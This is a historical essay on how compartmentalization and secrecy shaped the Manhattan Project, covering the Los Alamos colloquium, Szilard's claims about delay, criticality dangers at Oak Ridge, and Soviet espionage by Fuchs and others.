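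The library's policy also covered people who would be better at keeping secrets from outsiders if they knew more. A scientist who did not know which facts were sensitive might give one away by accident.

The weekly colloquium troubled Groves most. Anyone who attended regularly would get a fairly complete picture of the laboratory's problems and progress. Hans Bethe, who led the theoretical physicists, proposed the colloquium. The laboratory's Governing Board, made up of Oppenheimer, the division leaders and a few other senior staff, put Teller in charge of it in May 1943.

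Groves objected that the colloquium was a major security hazard and that people were discussing too much of the overall project. Oppenheimer replied that it was good for morale and would improve security, because scientists who understood the work would better understand why it had to be secret. Groves let the meetings continue on condition that technicians and other non-scientific employees stay out. He also banned discussion of the engineering work at the Met Lab and Oak Ridge and of the timetable for producing material, although the Department of Energy notes that Los Alamos badly needed to know about both. Speakers themselves could often skip matters of little scientific but great tactical value, and they sometimes left out the numbers.

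### Whether morale is a need to know

On a strict reading of Groves's rule, morale did not justify admitting anyone to the colloquium. A physicist could measure neutrons without hearing how the explosives work was going. Hawkins came close to conceding this when he wrote that the colloquium was the hardest of the laboratory's channels to justify on narrowly technical grounds. He thought its value lay in maintaining "the sense of common effort and responsibility".

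The rule could also be read more loosely to cover the purpose of the work, if understanding that purpose helps people do the work better. But the same argument applies to operators at Oak Ridge, whose managers gave them a false explanation instead of the real one. If Groves had accepted morale as a general reason for access, he would have had little compartmentalization left.

The uncertainty of research explains the compromise better than the argument about morale does, since that argument applied to technicians too. The laboratory defined staff members as people with scientific degrees or equivalent training, whom it presumed "capable of giving or receiving benefit" in technical discussions, so it was judging who could contribute. Morale may have been the easier argument to make to a general who disliked scientists getting involved in one another's work.

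Oppenheimer's claim about security is plausible for loyal people, since security officers elsewhere struggled to persuade workers to guard a secret that the officers could not explain. The claim does not apply to anyone who meant to pass information on, such as Klaus Fuchs, a physicist in the British team at Los Alamos who was spying for the Soviet Union.

### Life behind the fence

In return for their freedom inside the laboratory, the staff accepted restrictions on nearly everything else. Until the fall of 1944 they could not travel beyond a limited local area or meet acquaintances outside the project except on laboratory business or in a personal emergency. Hawkins recalled that nobody was satisfied with the definition of an emergency, though a small group thought the restrictions too lenient. Army security men watched the nearby towns, and security officers listened to some long-distance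 telephone calls.

Soon after the laboratory opened, a rumour spread that somebody was secretly opening letters, and a few people produced evidence of varying quality. Oppenheimer protested to Groves, who investigated and found no censorship. Many members of the laboratory then asked for official mail censorship, which began in December 1943. Hawkins thought it helped to prevent careless disclosures.

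The restrictions were hardest on enlisted men. As the draft took young scientists and technicians, the Army assigned soldiers with technical training to the laboratory, and 29 percent of them had college degrees by May 1945. Many civilians had their families at Los Alamos, but the post had no housing for married enlisted men, and security rules kept these men from bringing their wives even to Santa Fe. The Army did not let them visit their families on leave until August 1944.

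The University of California held the contract for Los Alamos, but security rules excluded its officers from discussions of technical and administrative policy. Most of the military officers who ran the post did not know what the laboratory was doing.

### Condon's resignation

Condon resigned on 26 April 1943, after no more than about six weeks at Los Alamos. In his letter to Oppenheimer, he said that the District's policy of compartmentalization meant trying to do a very difficult job "with three hands tied behind your back". He objected to the barriers between Los Alamos and the project's other sites, which he believed would prevent effective contact with laboratories whose work Los Alamos had to coordinate with its own. Free discussion within Los Alamos could not solve that problem. Wikipedia's article *Edward Condon* connects the resignation to a quarrel in which Groves objected to a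 discussion between Oppenheimer and Compton.

The prospect of censorship and isolation also distressed Condon, but his complaint was about how he and his family would have to live. Official mail censorship was still months away, so he was reacting to plans and talk. In the 1968 interview he remembered Groves telling him that anyone who moved inside the fence would have to stay until six months after the war. Los Alamos had no high school then, so his high-school-age daughter would have had to live elsewhere. He also disliked the idea of accepting a commission. He found the site short of water and power, and Westinghouse wanted him back for its radar work. He did not single out any of these as decisive.

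Condon's memories were recorded twenty-five years later and need some caution. He told the interviewer that he had long believed he was the author of the Los Alamos lecture notes, until he saw a copy that credited the lectures to Serber. The letter is better evidence of what he wanted Oppenheimer to hear that April. It may not fully explain why he left, since a few months later he joined Lawrence's laboratory at Berkeley, where the same policy of compartmentalization applied but there were schools and his family did not have to live behind a fence.

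### The agreement with Chicago

Events that summer supported Condon's main objection. Groves and Conant had written in February that Oppenheimer would have "complete access to the scientific world" through Conant. But the June agreement limited exchanges between Los Alamos and the Met Lab to data useful to both.

According to Hawkins, the two laboratories could share chemical and metallurgical findings and certain nuclear properties of uranium, plutonium and other materials. They could also discuss when Los Alamos would need experimental amounts of uranium-235 and plutonium and when these would be available. They could not discuss anything that would let them compare when the bomb designers needed full production quantities with when the plants could deliver them.

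Tolman, Oppenheimer and Teller had doubts about the agreement. The ban on comparing schedules did the most obvious harm, because Los Alamos had to have a bomb design ready when the material arrived. Groves allowed three members of the laboratory to receive estimates of when large amounts of material would be produced, but during that first summer the estimates were vague and contradicted one another. The Governing Board complained that it could not schedule the work and that this would certainly cause unnecessary delay. It asked to keep a full-time representative at Oak Ridge. In November 1943 Oppenheimer received permission to visit the plants there instead, and the problem eased somewhat when material began to reach Los Alamos the following spring.

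According to Seidel, the Governing Board asked President Roosevelt, through Bush, for a letter, hoping it would raise morale and impress on the staff the need for secrecy. Roosevelt wrote to both Groves and Oppenheimer on 29 June. He told Groves that the project had to be "even more drastically guarded" than other secret war work, and asked him to thank the scientists for accepting "very special restrictions". Oppenheimer read his own letter aloud at a colloquium early in July. Hawkins reports that it considerably heartened the staff, although Roosevelt had not relaxed any of the restrictions.

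### Implosion and the value of open discussion

The laboratory faced its greatest technical crisis in the summer of 1944. It had organized itself around the gun design and treated implosion as a promising but difficult alternative. Then Emilio Segrè's group measured how often nuclei split on their own in plutonium from the reactor at Oak Ridge. The rate was so high that stray neutrons would start the chain reaction before a gun could bring the pieces together, and the bomb would blow itself apart with little effect. The gun would still work for uranium-235, but the plutonium that Hanford was being built to produce would be useless unless the laboratory could make implosion work.

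In August Oppenheimer reorganized most of the laboratory around implosion. Bacher took charge of a new Weapon Physics Division, and the chemist George Kistiakowsky led a new Explosives Division. Both took over groups from the experimental physics and ordnance divisions, and they shared facilities and sometimes people. The theoretical physicists assigned their groups to particular experimental groups, whose meetings they attended. The chemists and physicists who had been working on the plutonium gun moved readily to implosion. In March 1945 senior scientists formed the Cowpuncher Committee, named for its job of riding herd on the implosion program.

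Free discussion probably made this change easier. The scientific staff at Los Alamos already had access to one another's reports, whereas in a laboratory run strictly on need to know, somebody would have had to decide what each transferred scientist could now learn. Hawkins does not make this comparison, and other things also helped. Fermi came from Chicago that September to lead a new division, and later in the year Oppenheimer arranged for a group of rocket engineers at the California Institute of Technology to take on part of the work. The following spring, Los Alamos and the rocket group agreed that their exchange of information was inadequate and had to improve it.

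Hawkins gives two more direct examples of what discussion achieved. The British physicist Geoffrey Taylor, an expert on the motion of fluids, showed the laboratory's nuclear physicists that when a light material pushes a heavy one, the boundary between them is unstable. The laboratory used this principle in designing the implosion bomb. Niels Bohr, who first visited in December 1943, found that daily production problems had drawn the physicists away from basic questions about fission, and his interest led to new experiments that answered several of them. Both men were visitors who could talk to people across the laboratory. But Bohr's example also shows that open discussion had not been enough, because the laboratory's physicists already had it and still neglected these questions.

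Historians give much of the credit to the way the laboratory worked as a community. The Department of Energy, whose account draws partly on *Critical Assembly*, a technical history by Lillian Hoddeson and colleagues, calls the colloquium "an integrating force within the lab". In *Who Was J. Robert Oppenheimer?*, Thorpe and Shapin (2000) emphasize Oppenheimer's charisma, meaning authority that comes from the personal qualities people see in a leader and not from his office. They argue that people at Los Alamos never agreed on whether it was an Army base, a university department or something else, so its rules about who could talk to whom were always open to dispute. Many scientists accepted an open and fairly equal order because Oppenheimer vouched for it and seemed to embody it. Robert Wilson, who later called a meeting at the laboratory to discuss the consequences of the bomb, described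 him as "our leader in every respect".

The evidence for this explanation comes largely from participants' statements, often made long afterward. Bethe, for example, praised the wartime laboratory at a memorial service for Oppenheimer in 1967. Thorpe and Shapin caution that such praise was not universal and came mostly from scientists, especially physicists. The laboratory admitted scientists to the colloquium but excluded technicians, who might have given a different account of how much open discussion mattered.

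## The cost in time and safety

Szilard campaigned for secrecy in atomic physics before almost anyone else, but five years later he wrote one of the most detailed complaints about its effects. His *Proposed Conversation with Bush*, dated 28 February 1944, is a set of notes for a meeting with Vannevar Bush, written while Szilard was working at the Met Lab. He argued that the barriers between American scientists had lost the project time, money and inventions that nobody would ever hear about.

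He first estimated the total delay after the war, when he told a special Senate committee on atomic energy on 10 December 1945 that compartmentalization had held up the bomb by at least eighteen months. When a senator pressed him, he guessed that the project could have produced a bomb around the spring of 1944. Eighteen months before the July 1945 test was January 1944, so his two estimates agree only roughly.

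### The argument for eighteen months

Szilard first told the senators about Columbia University, where he said that he, Fermi and their colleagues had already made nuclear measurements from which anyone could have calculated that a small amount of separated uranium-235 would make a bomb. From the autumn of 1940 the rules prohibited them from exchanging views freely with Urey's isotope-separation group, also at Columbia, and nobody combined what the two groups knew. British physicists, who could talk to one another, reached the conclusion, and their government told Washington in the middle of 1941. Szilard said that if the Americans had understood this in the autumn of 1940, they would most likely have had bombs before the invasion of Europe.

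His account shows that the measurements were less ready to use than this suggests. In 1939 he and Walter Zinn made measurements that bore on how easily uranium-235 splits, but he never worked them up or wrote them down, which he blamed on discouragement. In November 1940 Columbia's new contracts barred him and Fermi from learning about a Navy-funded centrifuge, a spinning machine that separates isotopes by weight, although he had discussed ideas for such a machine with Urey earlier that year. Szilard was sure that they would have done the simple calculations if Urey had known their figure and if they had expected the government to support isotope separation. The rules explain why Urey didn't have the figure, but not the lack of support.

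The British did not have good measurements either. Around February 1940 the refugee physicists Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, then in Birmingham, asked how much pure uranium-235 would sustain an explosive chain reaction. The American Nuclear Society's *The Frisch-Peierls memorandum* explains that they used rough estimates and arrived at about 600 grams. The modern figure is about 46 kilograms, some 75 times more, because they overestimated how readily the nucleus splits. Alarmed that German scientists might have the same idea, they informed the British government. Better data from Columbia would have made the bomb look harder to build and might have caused less alarm.

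The dates are a bigger problem for Szilard's argument. Frisch and Peierls made their calculation more than six months before the barrier he complained about. During those months Fermi, Szilard and Urey were free to discuss the same question, but they missed it. Columbia's physicists were trying to get a chain reaction in ordinary uranium, which depends on slow neutrons, and hardly anyone had asked what fast neutrons would do in pure uranium-235. Fermi wanted to know whether a reactor would work and took little interest in a bomb. Compartmentalization can't have caused the oversight, though it may have kept the two Columbia groups from correcting it that winter.

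Szilard's date for the barrier fits the rules that the National Defense Research Committee had adopted that June, so the delay he thought most important happened under civilian scientists, before Groves took charge.

### What the British knew

Britain was not as free of barriers as Szilard said. The idea came from a conversation between two men, and the official committee that took up their work, code-named MAUD, at first excluded both because of their foreign origins. But Britain did have a small group of physicists who could follow the idea from nuclear theory to methods of separation. In July 1941 the committee reported that ten kilograms was enough for an enormous explosion and that existing aircraft could carry the bomb. The committee expected a bomb to be ready in about two years, according to the Atomic Heritage Foundation's *The Frisch-Peierls Memorandum*, but it took four.

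Szilard had a stronger case about how the British findings were handled in America. According to the Atomic Heritage Foundation, American scientists had been in contact with the MAUD committee since the autumn of 1940. But Szilard complained in his notes that Lyman Briggs, the chairman of the federal uranium committee, had kept pertinent information from its members "for reasons unknown". In August 1941 the Birmingham physicist Mark Oliphant came to the United States, partly to find out why the Americans had not responded, and discovered that Briggs had locked the British reports in his safe.

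In Szilard's other example from 1941, British visitors had instructions not to talk to him or Fermi about how to set off a bomb, though they could discuss it with the physicist Eugene Wigner. Fermi and Szilard had ideas on the subject and no American colleague was working on it, so the visitors were the only people it would have been useful to tell.

### Would an earlier idea have meant an earlier bomb?

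If the Columbia physicists had reached the British report's conclusion in the autumn of 1940, they would have been about nine months ahead of it. The government would still have had to act on their discovery, probably with a delay similar to the one that followed the British report. That report arrived in July 1941, and according to Smyth the uranium program was not reorganized until December. Szilard's figure of eighteen months is right only if an earlier start would also have prevented later delays, and he did not show how it would have.

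The time it took to build the factories does not by itself refute Szilard, because a plant begun nine months sooner might have been finished nine months sooner. It is less plausible that anyone would have begun one that early. In the autumn of 1940 the United States was not at war, and nobody had separated more than tiny samples of uranium-235. Goldberg (1995), in *Big Science*, points out that the federal government spent almost nothing on physics before the war, and that Roosevelt's first grant for uranium research was $6,000. Szilard complained that the work had too little money until December 1941. A convincing argument for a small bomb might have released the money a year earlier, or it might have met the same disbelief Szilard had faced since 1933.

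Once the project had funding, the date of the first uranium bomb depended on the supply of uranium-235, which came from plants that thousands of people were running as fast as they could. In *Memorandum by General Leslie R. Groves, to Secretary of War Stimson*, written on 23 April 1945, Groves expected the first gun-type bomb about 1 August, a second before the end of the year, and later ones about every sixty days. He did not think the design needed a full-scale test.

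By contrast, scientific difficulties delayed the plutonium implosion bomb, which Groves had hoped to have by the late spring of 1945. More discussion could in principle have helped with those difficulties, but the people working on implosion were at Los Alamos, where scientists already talked freely.

Scientists were also poor judges of how long the work would take. Late in 1942 Compton wrote that plutonium production had a 99 percent chance of success and that the first bomb would be ready in 1944, followed by one a month in 1945. In his memoir, quoted in Isegoria's *He was invited by Compton*, Groves calls this by far the most optimistic estimate he ever received and says that existing knowledge did not justify it. Szilard's guess of spring 1944 assumes a schedule about as fast as Compton's, which the project failed to meet.

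Szilard's figure of eighteen months is therefore best treated as a guess. Secrecy probably delayed the American decision, perhaps by some months, but the evidence does not allow a firm number.

### The other losses on Szilard's list

Szilard also listed smaller losses that he knew about personally. Several are easier to check than the claim about the bomb as a whole, because he named the specific information that was withheld.

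| What the project lost | The barrier that Szilard blamed | Time lost, by his account |
|---|---|---|
| The idea of a small uranium-235 bomb | Limits on discussion between Columbia's groups | No figure in 1944; at least eighteen months in his 1945 testimony |
| Magnesium as a way of making uranium metal | Nobody told him that Urey's project had the compound he needed | From 1941 to the middle of 1942 |
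| An early start on the theory of setting off a bomb | Officials withheld information from Edward Teller | No figure |
| Early recognition that plutonium had to be very pure | An order in January 1942 to stop talking to Teller | Six months |
| Progress on the centrifuge | Westinghouse engineers could not tell key colleagues why it mattered | No figure |

The magnesium case is the most persuasive. Reactors needed tons of pure uranium metal, which was scarce. Szilard believed that heating uranium tetrafluoride with magnesium would produce it, but he did not know that Urey's project already had the tetrafluoride. In 1942 he persuaded the Brush Beryllium Company to try a few simple experiments, which worked. Frank Spedding, a college chemist, then turned his laboratory into a factory that made two tons of the metal a day.

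A shortage of metal was holding up the reactor work. Smyth reports that by February 1941 a lack of materials had delayed Columbia's larger experiments. By Szilard's account, Fermi's group had a working reactor within two days of receiving enough pure material in December 1942. If officials had shared one fact about tetrafluoride in 1941, that reactor might have run some months earlier. Sharing it would not have sped up the separation plants at Oak Ridge, however, and Hanford would still have had to be designed and built.

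The six months lost on plutonium purification probably made no difference in the end, because only the gun design needed extremely pure metal, and Los Alamos abandoned the plutonium gun in 1944. Light elements mixed into plutonium give off stray neutrons, but implosion brought the material together so fast that chemists could relax the purity standard.

Szilard thought the most important loss, which nobody could measure, was the separation methods American scientists might have invented if officials had told them enough to interest them. He called both the diffusion plant and the magnetic plant clumsy. He argued that no one can predict who will invent something better, so the sensible policy is to give the basic facts to many able people. Since no one could know which methods had gone uninvented, Szilard could not show that the project had lost any.

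### Narrow questions

Szilard's notes also describe a subtler cost, which Met Lab scientists called the "question-answer" game. Officials or contractors sent the laboratory a narrow question and used the answer without letting the scientists see what decision it was for.

Szilard's main example was the spacing of the Hanford reactors. If someone asked only what distance would be safe, the scientists would make the most pessimistic assumptions they could and answer ten miles. The builders then had to lay 180 miles of road and 160 miles of railroad. If the builders had asked for a reasonable compromise between safety and the waste of men, materials and time, Szilard wrote, the answer would have been very different. Asking such narrow questions could cause delay even when every answer was correct.

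Something similar had happened in 1941, when Szilard and Fermi sat on an advisory subcommittee about bombs made from uranium-235. Officials asked the members mainly whether uranium that split spontaneously would make such a bomb hard to set off, and did not let them consider the problem as a whole. Szilard asked for a caveat in the recommendation but never saw the final text, so he did not know what he had recommended.

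Szilard also complained about decisions that the scientists had known about and opposed at the time. In 1942 the Army hired the engineering firm Stone and Webster to help build the plutonium plants, and the Chicago scientists thought that it could not do the job. Szilard says that officials took four months to agree. He blamed another five months of delay on a decision to build an experimental reactor in Tennessee instead of near Chicago. Nobody had given the scientists the authority to advise on such decisions. Lifting compartmentalization would not by itself have given it to them, though Szilard argued that a committee of scientists from all the projects could not work while compartmentalization lasted.

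Orders to concentrate on one line of work also caused delays. On 30 March 1944 Compton asked whether a liquid alloy of lead and bismuth could safely touch beryllium. Szilard (1944) replied the same day that he had asked for this research four and a half months earlier, but that the man responsible could not assign anyone to it because of directives to work only on water cooling.

Szilard thought the rules had also worn people down. He wrote that one could plot morale at Chicago by counting the office lights on after dinner in Eckhart Hall, and that "at present the lights are out". This is one unhappy man's impression, but it suggests that Oppenheimer was right to worry about morale when he defended the colloquium at Los Alamos.

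### Even odds at Hanford and Oak Ridge

In February 1944 Szilard thought that the Hanford reactors, one of the two largest production projects, had "hardly more than a fifty-fifty chance" of running for a reasonable time. He doubted that the odds were better for the other, the K-25 gaseous diffusion plant at Oak Ridge, and he expected the magnetic plant to supply only a fraction of the uranium needed. By the summer of 1945 Hanford had produced the plutonium for the New Mexico test and the Nagasaki bomb, and K-25 had helped enrich the uranium for the Hiroshima bomb.

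If each plant had even odds and the outcomes were independent, both would have worked a quarter of the time, so their success doesn't prove the odds were wrong. But Szilard had used the bad odds as evidence that excluding scientists had led to reckless decisions, and the outcome supports that argument less than he expected.

Szilard had sound reasons to worry about Hanford. Du Pont, the chemical company that built and ran the plant, was going straight from an air-cooled reactor of 1,000 kilowatts to three water-cooled reactors of 250,000 kilowatts each. The scientists wanted an intermediate water-cooled plant of 10,000 or 20,000 kilowatts first. Four months before the scheduled start, du Pont had still not worked out how to seal about 50,000 pieces of uranium in aluminium cans to keep water out. Szilard also passed on Wigner's warning that the graphite might change size under bombardment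 and break a structure with very narrow tolerances. The graphite did swell, though over more than a year rather than the few weeks Szilard feared, and the swelling contributed to the shutdown of the first reactor in March 1946.

The reactor nearly failed for a reason that Szilard did not mention. Operators started it in late September 1944 and raised its power to about 9,000 kilowatts. After a few hours the power began to fall, and within a day the chain reaction had stopped. Some hours later the reactor could run again, but then its power fell once more.

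John Wheeler, a physicist working with du Pont, worked out from the timing why the chain reaction had stopped. Uranium fission produces iodine-135, half of which decays into xenon-135 in about 6.6 hours. Xenon-135 absorbs slow neutrons nearly four thousand times more readily than uranium-235 does. As the xenon built up, it absorbed neutrons that the chain reaction needed. With the reactor off, half of the xenon decayed about every nine hours, and the chain reaction could start again.

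Adding more uranium would supply enough extra neutrons to make up for those the xenon absorbed. Wigner's design had 1,500 fuel channels, arranged in a rough circle on the face of the graphite block. Du Pont's engineers had added 504 more in the corners in case of unexpected problems, for a total of 2,004. Operators loaded the extra channels, and by February 1945 the reactor had reached its full power of 250,000 kilowatts, which it could not have done with Wigner's 1,500 channels alone.

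This counts against Szilard's view of du Pont. He had complained that its pursuit of safety was causing delays, and that by June 1943 it had withdrawn most of its changes to Wigner's design. The extra channels were one change that stayed, and they came from du Pont's engineers, though the company had turned down offers of help from Fermi and Wigner. However, the trouble appeared at 9,000 kilowatts, so a pilot plant of the size the scientists had asked for would very likely have exposed it earlier. Neither Chicago nor du Pont knew about the xenon, so more openness between them would not have revealed it.

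### Groves, Goldberg and Franck

Groves thought compartmentalization had sped up the work by keeping people at their own jobs. He also said he had guarded against delay. At Oppenheimer's security hearing in 1954, he testified that Stimson had told him to save even a single day where he could. Anyone on the project who thought something would delay its completion by even a day had a duty to telephone Groves directly.

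That instruction could uncover a late shipment or an obstructive official, but not the kind of delay Szilard described, because he did not know that Urey had the tetrafluoride and so had nothing to report. Groves's answer was better on dates, because the most damaging failure on Szilard's list happened before the Army was involved.

The historian Goldberg defended Groves against writers who had credited the bomb mainly to the scientists. *Who Was the Man Behind the Manhattan Project?* (Isenstein, 1995) reports his view that Groves "was a genius at putting large organizations together". Goldberg says that Groves, on his first day in charge, got the highest priority rating for scarce materials by threatening to tell the President that the official responsible did not think the project important. In Isenstein's summary, Groves made it possible for the country to finish the bomb in less than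 three years by dividing the project's tasks into manageable pieces and putting them back together.

Goldberg's argument is strong on logistics, but it does not settle the question about secrecy, because a manager can divide work among groups and still let them talk, as Oppenheimer did. In *Big Science*, Goldberg also argued that the bomb did not depend on new science. If he was right, conversations among physicists affected the schedule less than Szilard thought. But he acknowledged in the same essay that engineers who work close to scientists pick up ideas they might not have had otherwise, a benefit that compartmentalization reduces.

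James Franck, the Nobel laureate who had directed the Met Lab's chemists, came closer to Szilard's view of the harm secrecy had done. Szilard blamed Franck's resignation from that post mostly on directives from people who did not understand the work. Franck nevertheless judged that the secrecy had been necessary, and his verdict is credible because he had experienced the harm himself. But it does not establish which rules were necessary, and a rule against telling Germany about uranium metal is much easier to defend than one against telling Szilard.

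### Wet uranium at Oak Ridge

Compartmentalization put workers at Oak Ridge in physical danger, as Feynman recounted in a 1975 lecture. His details need some caution because he was recalling events from thirty years earlier and liked a good story, but the physics behind the account is easy to check.

Los Alamos was having trouble with Oak Ridge's measurements of uranium enrichment, and Segrè insisted on going there to see how the staff made them. He saw men wheeling a large container of uranium dissolved in water and learned that they planned to handle it the same way after enrichment. Ordinary workers did not know what the material was for. According to Feynman, the Army officers above them knew roughly how much uranium-235 a bomb needed and considered the plant safe because it would never have that much in one place, but they did not know that a chain reaction can start with less uranium-235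 when it is dissolved in water.

According to the American Nuclear Society, a bare sphere of uranium-235 metal has to weigh about 46 kilograms to sustain a chain reaction. It would be about 17 centimetres across. Most of the neutrons inside it are moving fast, and many escape through the surface without splitting a nucleus. In a water solution, neutrons collide with hydrogen nuclei, which weigh almost the same as they do, and lose much of their energy at each collision. Slow neutrons are several hundred times more likely than fast ones to split a uranium-235 nucleus, so a much smaller quantity can sustain a reaction in solution.

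The current American safety standard for such solutions, ANSI/ANS-8.1, sets a limit of 760 grams of uranium-235, slightly below the smallest amount that could sustain a reaction. That amount, dissolved in roughly 15 litres of water, is about a sixtieth of the figure for bare metal. Feynman remembered the ratio as about a hundredth, which is a little too low for a plain solution. Los Alamos had sustained a reaction with less in its first small reactor, which in May 1944 ran on about 565 grams dissolved in water, inside a shell of beryllium oxide that reflected neutrons. A solution over the limit would not explode like a bomb, because heat and bubbles soon push it apart, but the radiation could kill anyone standing near it.

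Oppenheimer had theorists at Los Alamos calculate safe quantities and sent Feynman to Oak Ridge. Feynman found large stores of drums in which neutrons from one group could reach another, even through a wall. Much of the remedy was simple, such as spacing the containers apart and adding cadmium, which absorbs neutrons, to the solutions. But the staff had to understand the reasons for such rules to apply them in a plant whose layout and stocks kept changing.

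The Army did not want to tell the plant's engineers how the process worked. Oppenheimer had told Feynman to say, if this happened, that Los Alamos could not accept responsibility for the plant's safety unless the people there knew. The officer in charge asked for a few minutes to think and then agreed. Feynman explained neutrons to the engineers, who then redesigned parts of the plant.

This is a clearer harm than Szilard's eighteen months. Not knowing a specific fact endangered the staff's lives, and they began to correct the problem once they learned it. It also shows a weakness in the need-to-know test, because the officers who decided what workers needed to know did not understand the hazard.

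Accidents could still happen after the hazard was understood. In June 1958, enriched uranium solution accidentally collected in a drum at Oak Ridge's Y-12 plant, the former magnetic separation plant, and started a chain reaction. Eight workers received significant radiation doses, and all survived.

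## What the secrecy stopped and what leaked

Groves had to hide the atomic bomb project from the American public, and he also hoped, in words that Shapin quotes, "to keep as much knowledge as possible from all other nations", allies included. His system kept the secret from Germany and Japan, and for the most part from the American public, but not from the Soviet Union. The bomb is often called the best-kept secret of the Second World War, which is therefore only partly true. Where the secrecy worked, it may have been worth some of the delay and danger that Szilard and Feynman described.

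### Germany and Japan

Early in 1944, when Allied intelligence suggested that Germany might be well advanced toward a bomb, the Military Policy Committee reported that nobody had discovered Axis espionage against the project, "although there have been suspicious indications". According to the National Counterintelligence Center, project leaders found no evidence of Axis espionage throughout the war. That finding proves little by itself, because the same investigators missed the Soviet spies at Los Alamos.

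The Germans' surprise is better evidence. After Germany's defeat, the British held its leading nuclear physicists at Farm Hall, an English country house, and recorded their conversations with hidden microphones. David Holloway, a historian of the Soviet bomb, describes their reaction to Hiroshima in the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *David Holloway's Interview*, recorded in 2018. When the six o'clock news reported the attack on 6 August 1945, Werner Heisenberg, the German project's best-known theorist, supposed that some dilettante had talked the Americans into believing they had an atomic bomb. By the nine o'clock news the Germans accepted that the bomb was atomic, but Heisenberg was still unclear about how much material one needed. Japan's government sent the physicist Yoshio Nishina to Hiroshima to find out what kind of weapon had destroyed the city.

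Secrecy was probably not the main reason Germany failed to build a bomb. Holloway has seen an estimate that the whole German project employed about 1,000 people. When Albert Speer, the armaments minister, asked Heisenberg in 1942 how much money he needed, Heisenberg named so small a sum that Speer concluded the physicists weren't serious. At most, secrecy kept German leaders from learning facts that might have made them push harder, above all the British finding that a few kilograms of uranium-235 would be enough. Germany had settled for a small program before Groves took charge in September 1942, so any credit for keeping those facts secret belongs to the British, to the physicists who withheld their papers and to Bush's civilian office.

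Groves's men also investigated every breakdown, fire and accident without an obvious cause as possible sabotage. The first large magnets at Oak Ridge failed because rust and dirt had got into their cooling oil. Somebody drove nails through the rubber covering of electric cables at the gaseous diffusion plant, and investigators suspected disgruntled employees but never found out who did it. The National Counterintelligence Center reports no confirmed case of sabotage by enemy agents.

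Japan interrupted the work once, apparently by accident. On 10 March 1945 one of the bomb-carrying balloons it was sending across the Pacific struck a power line in the Northwest. The surge tripped the safety devices on all three Hanford reactors and briefly shut them down.

### Congress, the public and Britain

By early 1944 the project needed at least $600 million for the next fiscal year, too much to hide in the Army's ordinary engineering budget. Stimson, Bush and General Marshall therefore briefed three leaders of the House in February, and Stimson and Bush briefed four senators in June. Those seven kept the secret from nearly all their colleagues. Albert Engel, a Michigan congressman on the House Appropriations Committee, had heard rumours of waste, and in February 1945 he refused to approve the new budget without more information. Stimson and another committee member persuaded him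 to drop his objections on the House floor in return for a visit to some of the sites, and in May he toured Oak Ridge with four colleagues. Harry Truman learned about the bomb only when he became President in April 1945.

Newspapers published parts of the secret. In late 1943 a *Washington Post* columnist reported that a Senate committee was about to investigate a half-billion-dollar War Department project in Washington State. Several Tennessee papers quoted the head of the state's draft system as saying that the Clinton Engineer Works, the Army's name for its Oak Ridge site, was producing a weapon that might end the war. The Office of Censorship had the stories withdrawn before they spread far. Few readers could have connected the two sites, and most Americans first heard of the project after Hiroshima.

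Even on this narrower test, "best-kept" is somewhat overstated. Britain's reading of the German Enigma ciphers has a stronger claim to that description, since the British public did not learn of it until the 1970s.

Britain was a partner and already knew of the secret, but Shapin reports Wellerstein's view that the "other nations" Groves had in mind "surely included the United Kingdom". Groves had some reason to worry about British security. Holloway identifies John Cairncross, one of five Soviet agents recruited at Cambridge, as the man who passed on the MAUD committee's report on the bomb. It reached Moscow in October 1941, nearly a year before Groves took over, so none of his rules could have prevented the leak.

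### The spies the Army caught

District investigators found about one hundred cases of suspected espionage. The most serious involved the Soviet Union, whose diplomats and trade officials recruited American Communists and sympathizers by arguing that Washington was withholding information and so delaying victory.

By February 1943 the FBI and Army agents on the West Coast knew that information was leaving Lawrence's laboratory at Berkeley. A leading Communist had advised a party member employed there to keep his job so that he could learn about the secret work. The employee and others passed what they learned to party members, who gave it to the Soviet vice consul in San Francisco. The laboratory dismissed the suspects. The Army then drafted those it could and gave them harmless postings where it could watch them.

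Less than a year later, a key scientist at the same laboratory met Soviet consular officials and told them about the reactor process, some chemical data and the newly arrived British scientists. He too lost his job. Reactors were mainly the Met Lab's responsibility, so either his work had required him to know about them or the barriers between laboratories had failed. Szilard said that under compartmentalization "significant matters gradually leak through anyway".

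By early 1944, a Soviet agent with engineering experience in both the United States and the Soviet Union had made contact with several Met Lab employees. By the time the FBI found out in April, he had sent considerable technical information to the Soviet consulate in New York. The laboratory dismissed the employees it suspected. The Army then posted one of them, a reserve officer, to northern Canada, and he took highly classified papers with him. Security officers had the papers removed from his baggage and sent him to the Pacific.

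In these cases investigators stopped leaks that had already begun. They learned about a spy in the project's Canadian branch only after the war, when Igor Gouzenko, a cipher clerk at the Soviet embassy in Ottawa, defected with the embassy's secrets. According to *Canadian Contributions to the Manhattan Project and Early Nuclear Research* (2021), the spy, British physicist Alan Nunn May, had stolen a sample of uranium-233, another isotope that can sustain a chain reaction, but Soviet spying in Canada produced nothing directly relevant to weapon design.

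### Fuchs, Hall and Greenglass

The Army caught none of the spies at Los Alamos, where the design secrets were. The National Counterintelligence Center says that District agents learned of the spying there in the late summer of 1945. Identifying the spies took far longer. Klehr and Haynes recount in *Project SOLO and the Seborers* (2019) that Klaus Fuchs confessed in early 1950, and that the FBI traced David Greenglass that June through Fuchs's courier, Harry Gold. The public learned about Theodore Hall only in 1995, when the government released Soviet cables that its codebreakers had deciphered decades earlier. Russian intelligence had tried to protect Hall by inventing a spy called "Perseus" whose description did not fit him.

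Fuchs was a refugee from Germany and a theorist in the British team. *Bruno Touschek in Glasgow. The making of a theoretical physicist* (2020) dates his arrest to 2 February 1950 and reports that he then admitted to passing information since 1943. In New York he worked on the gaseous diffusion method, and he gave the Soviets material about it before moving to Los Alamos in 1944. The National Counterintelligence Center dates his first disclosure to June 1945, which is too late.

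Holloway thinks the information about plutonium that Fuchs sent from Los Alamos was especially important. Soviet physicists had no plutonium to measure, so they did not know that its nuclei split on their own often enough to ruin a gun-type bomb. Fuchs told them this and also gave them a fairly detailed description of the implosion bomb that the Army tested in July 1945.

Stricter compartmentalization would have limited what Fuchs could pass on, but it would not have stopped him, because his work on the theory of implosion required many of the most important facts. It might have kept him from other groups' reports and from the colloquium. Shapin notes that Fuchs seems to have known little about plutonium production, and Groves had tried to keep production engineering out of discussions at Los Alamos. Fuchs's case therefore gives some support to Groves's rule, but the most damaging mistake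 came earlier, when officials cleared him.

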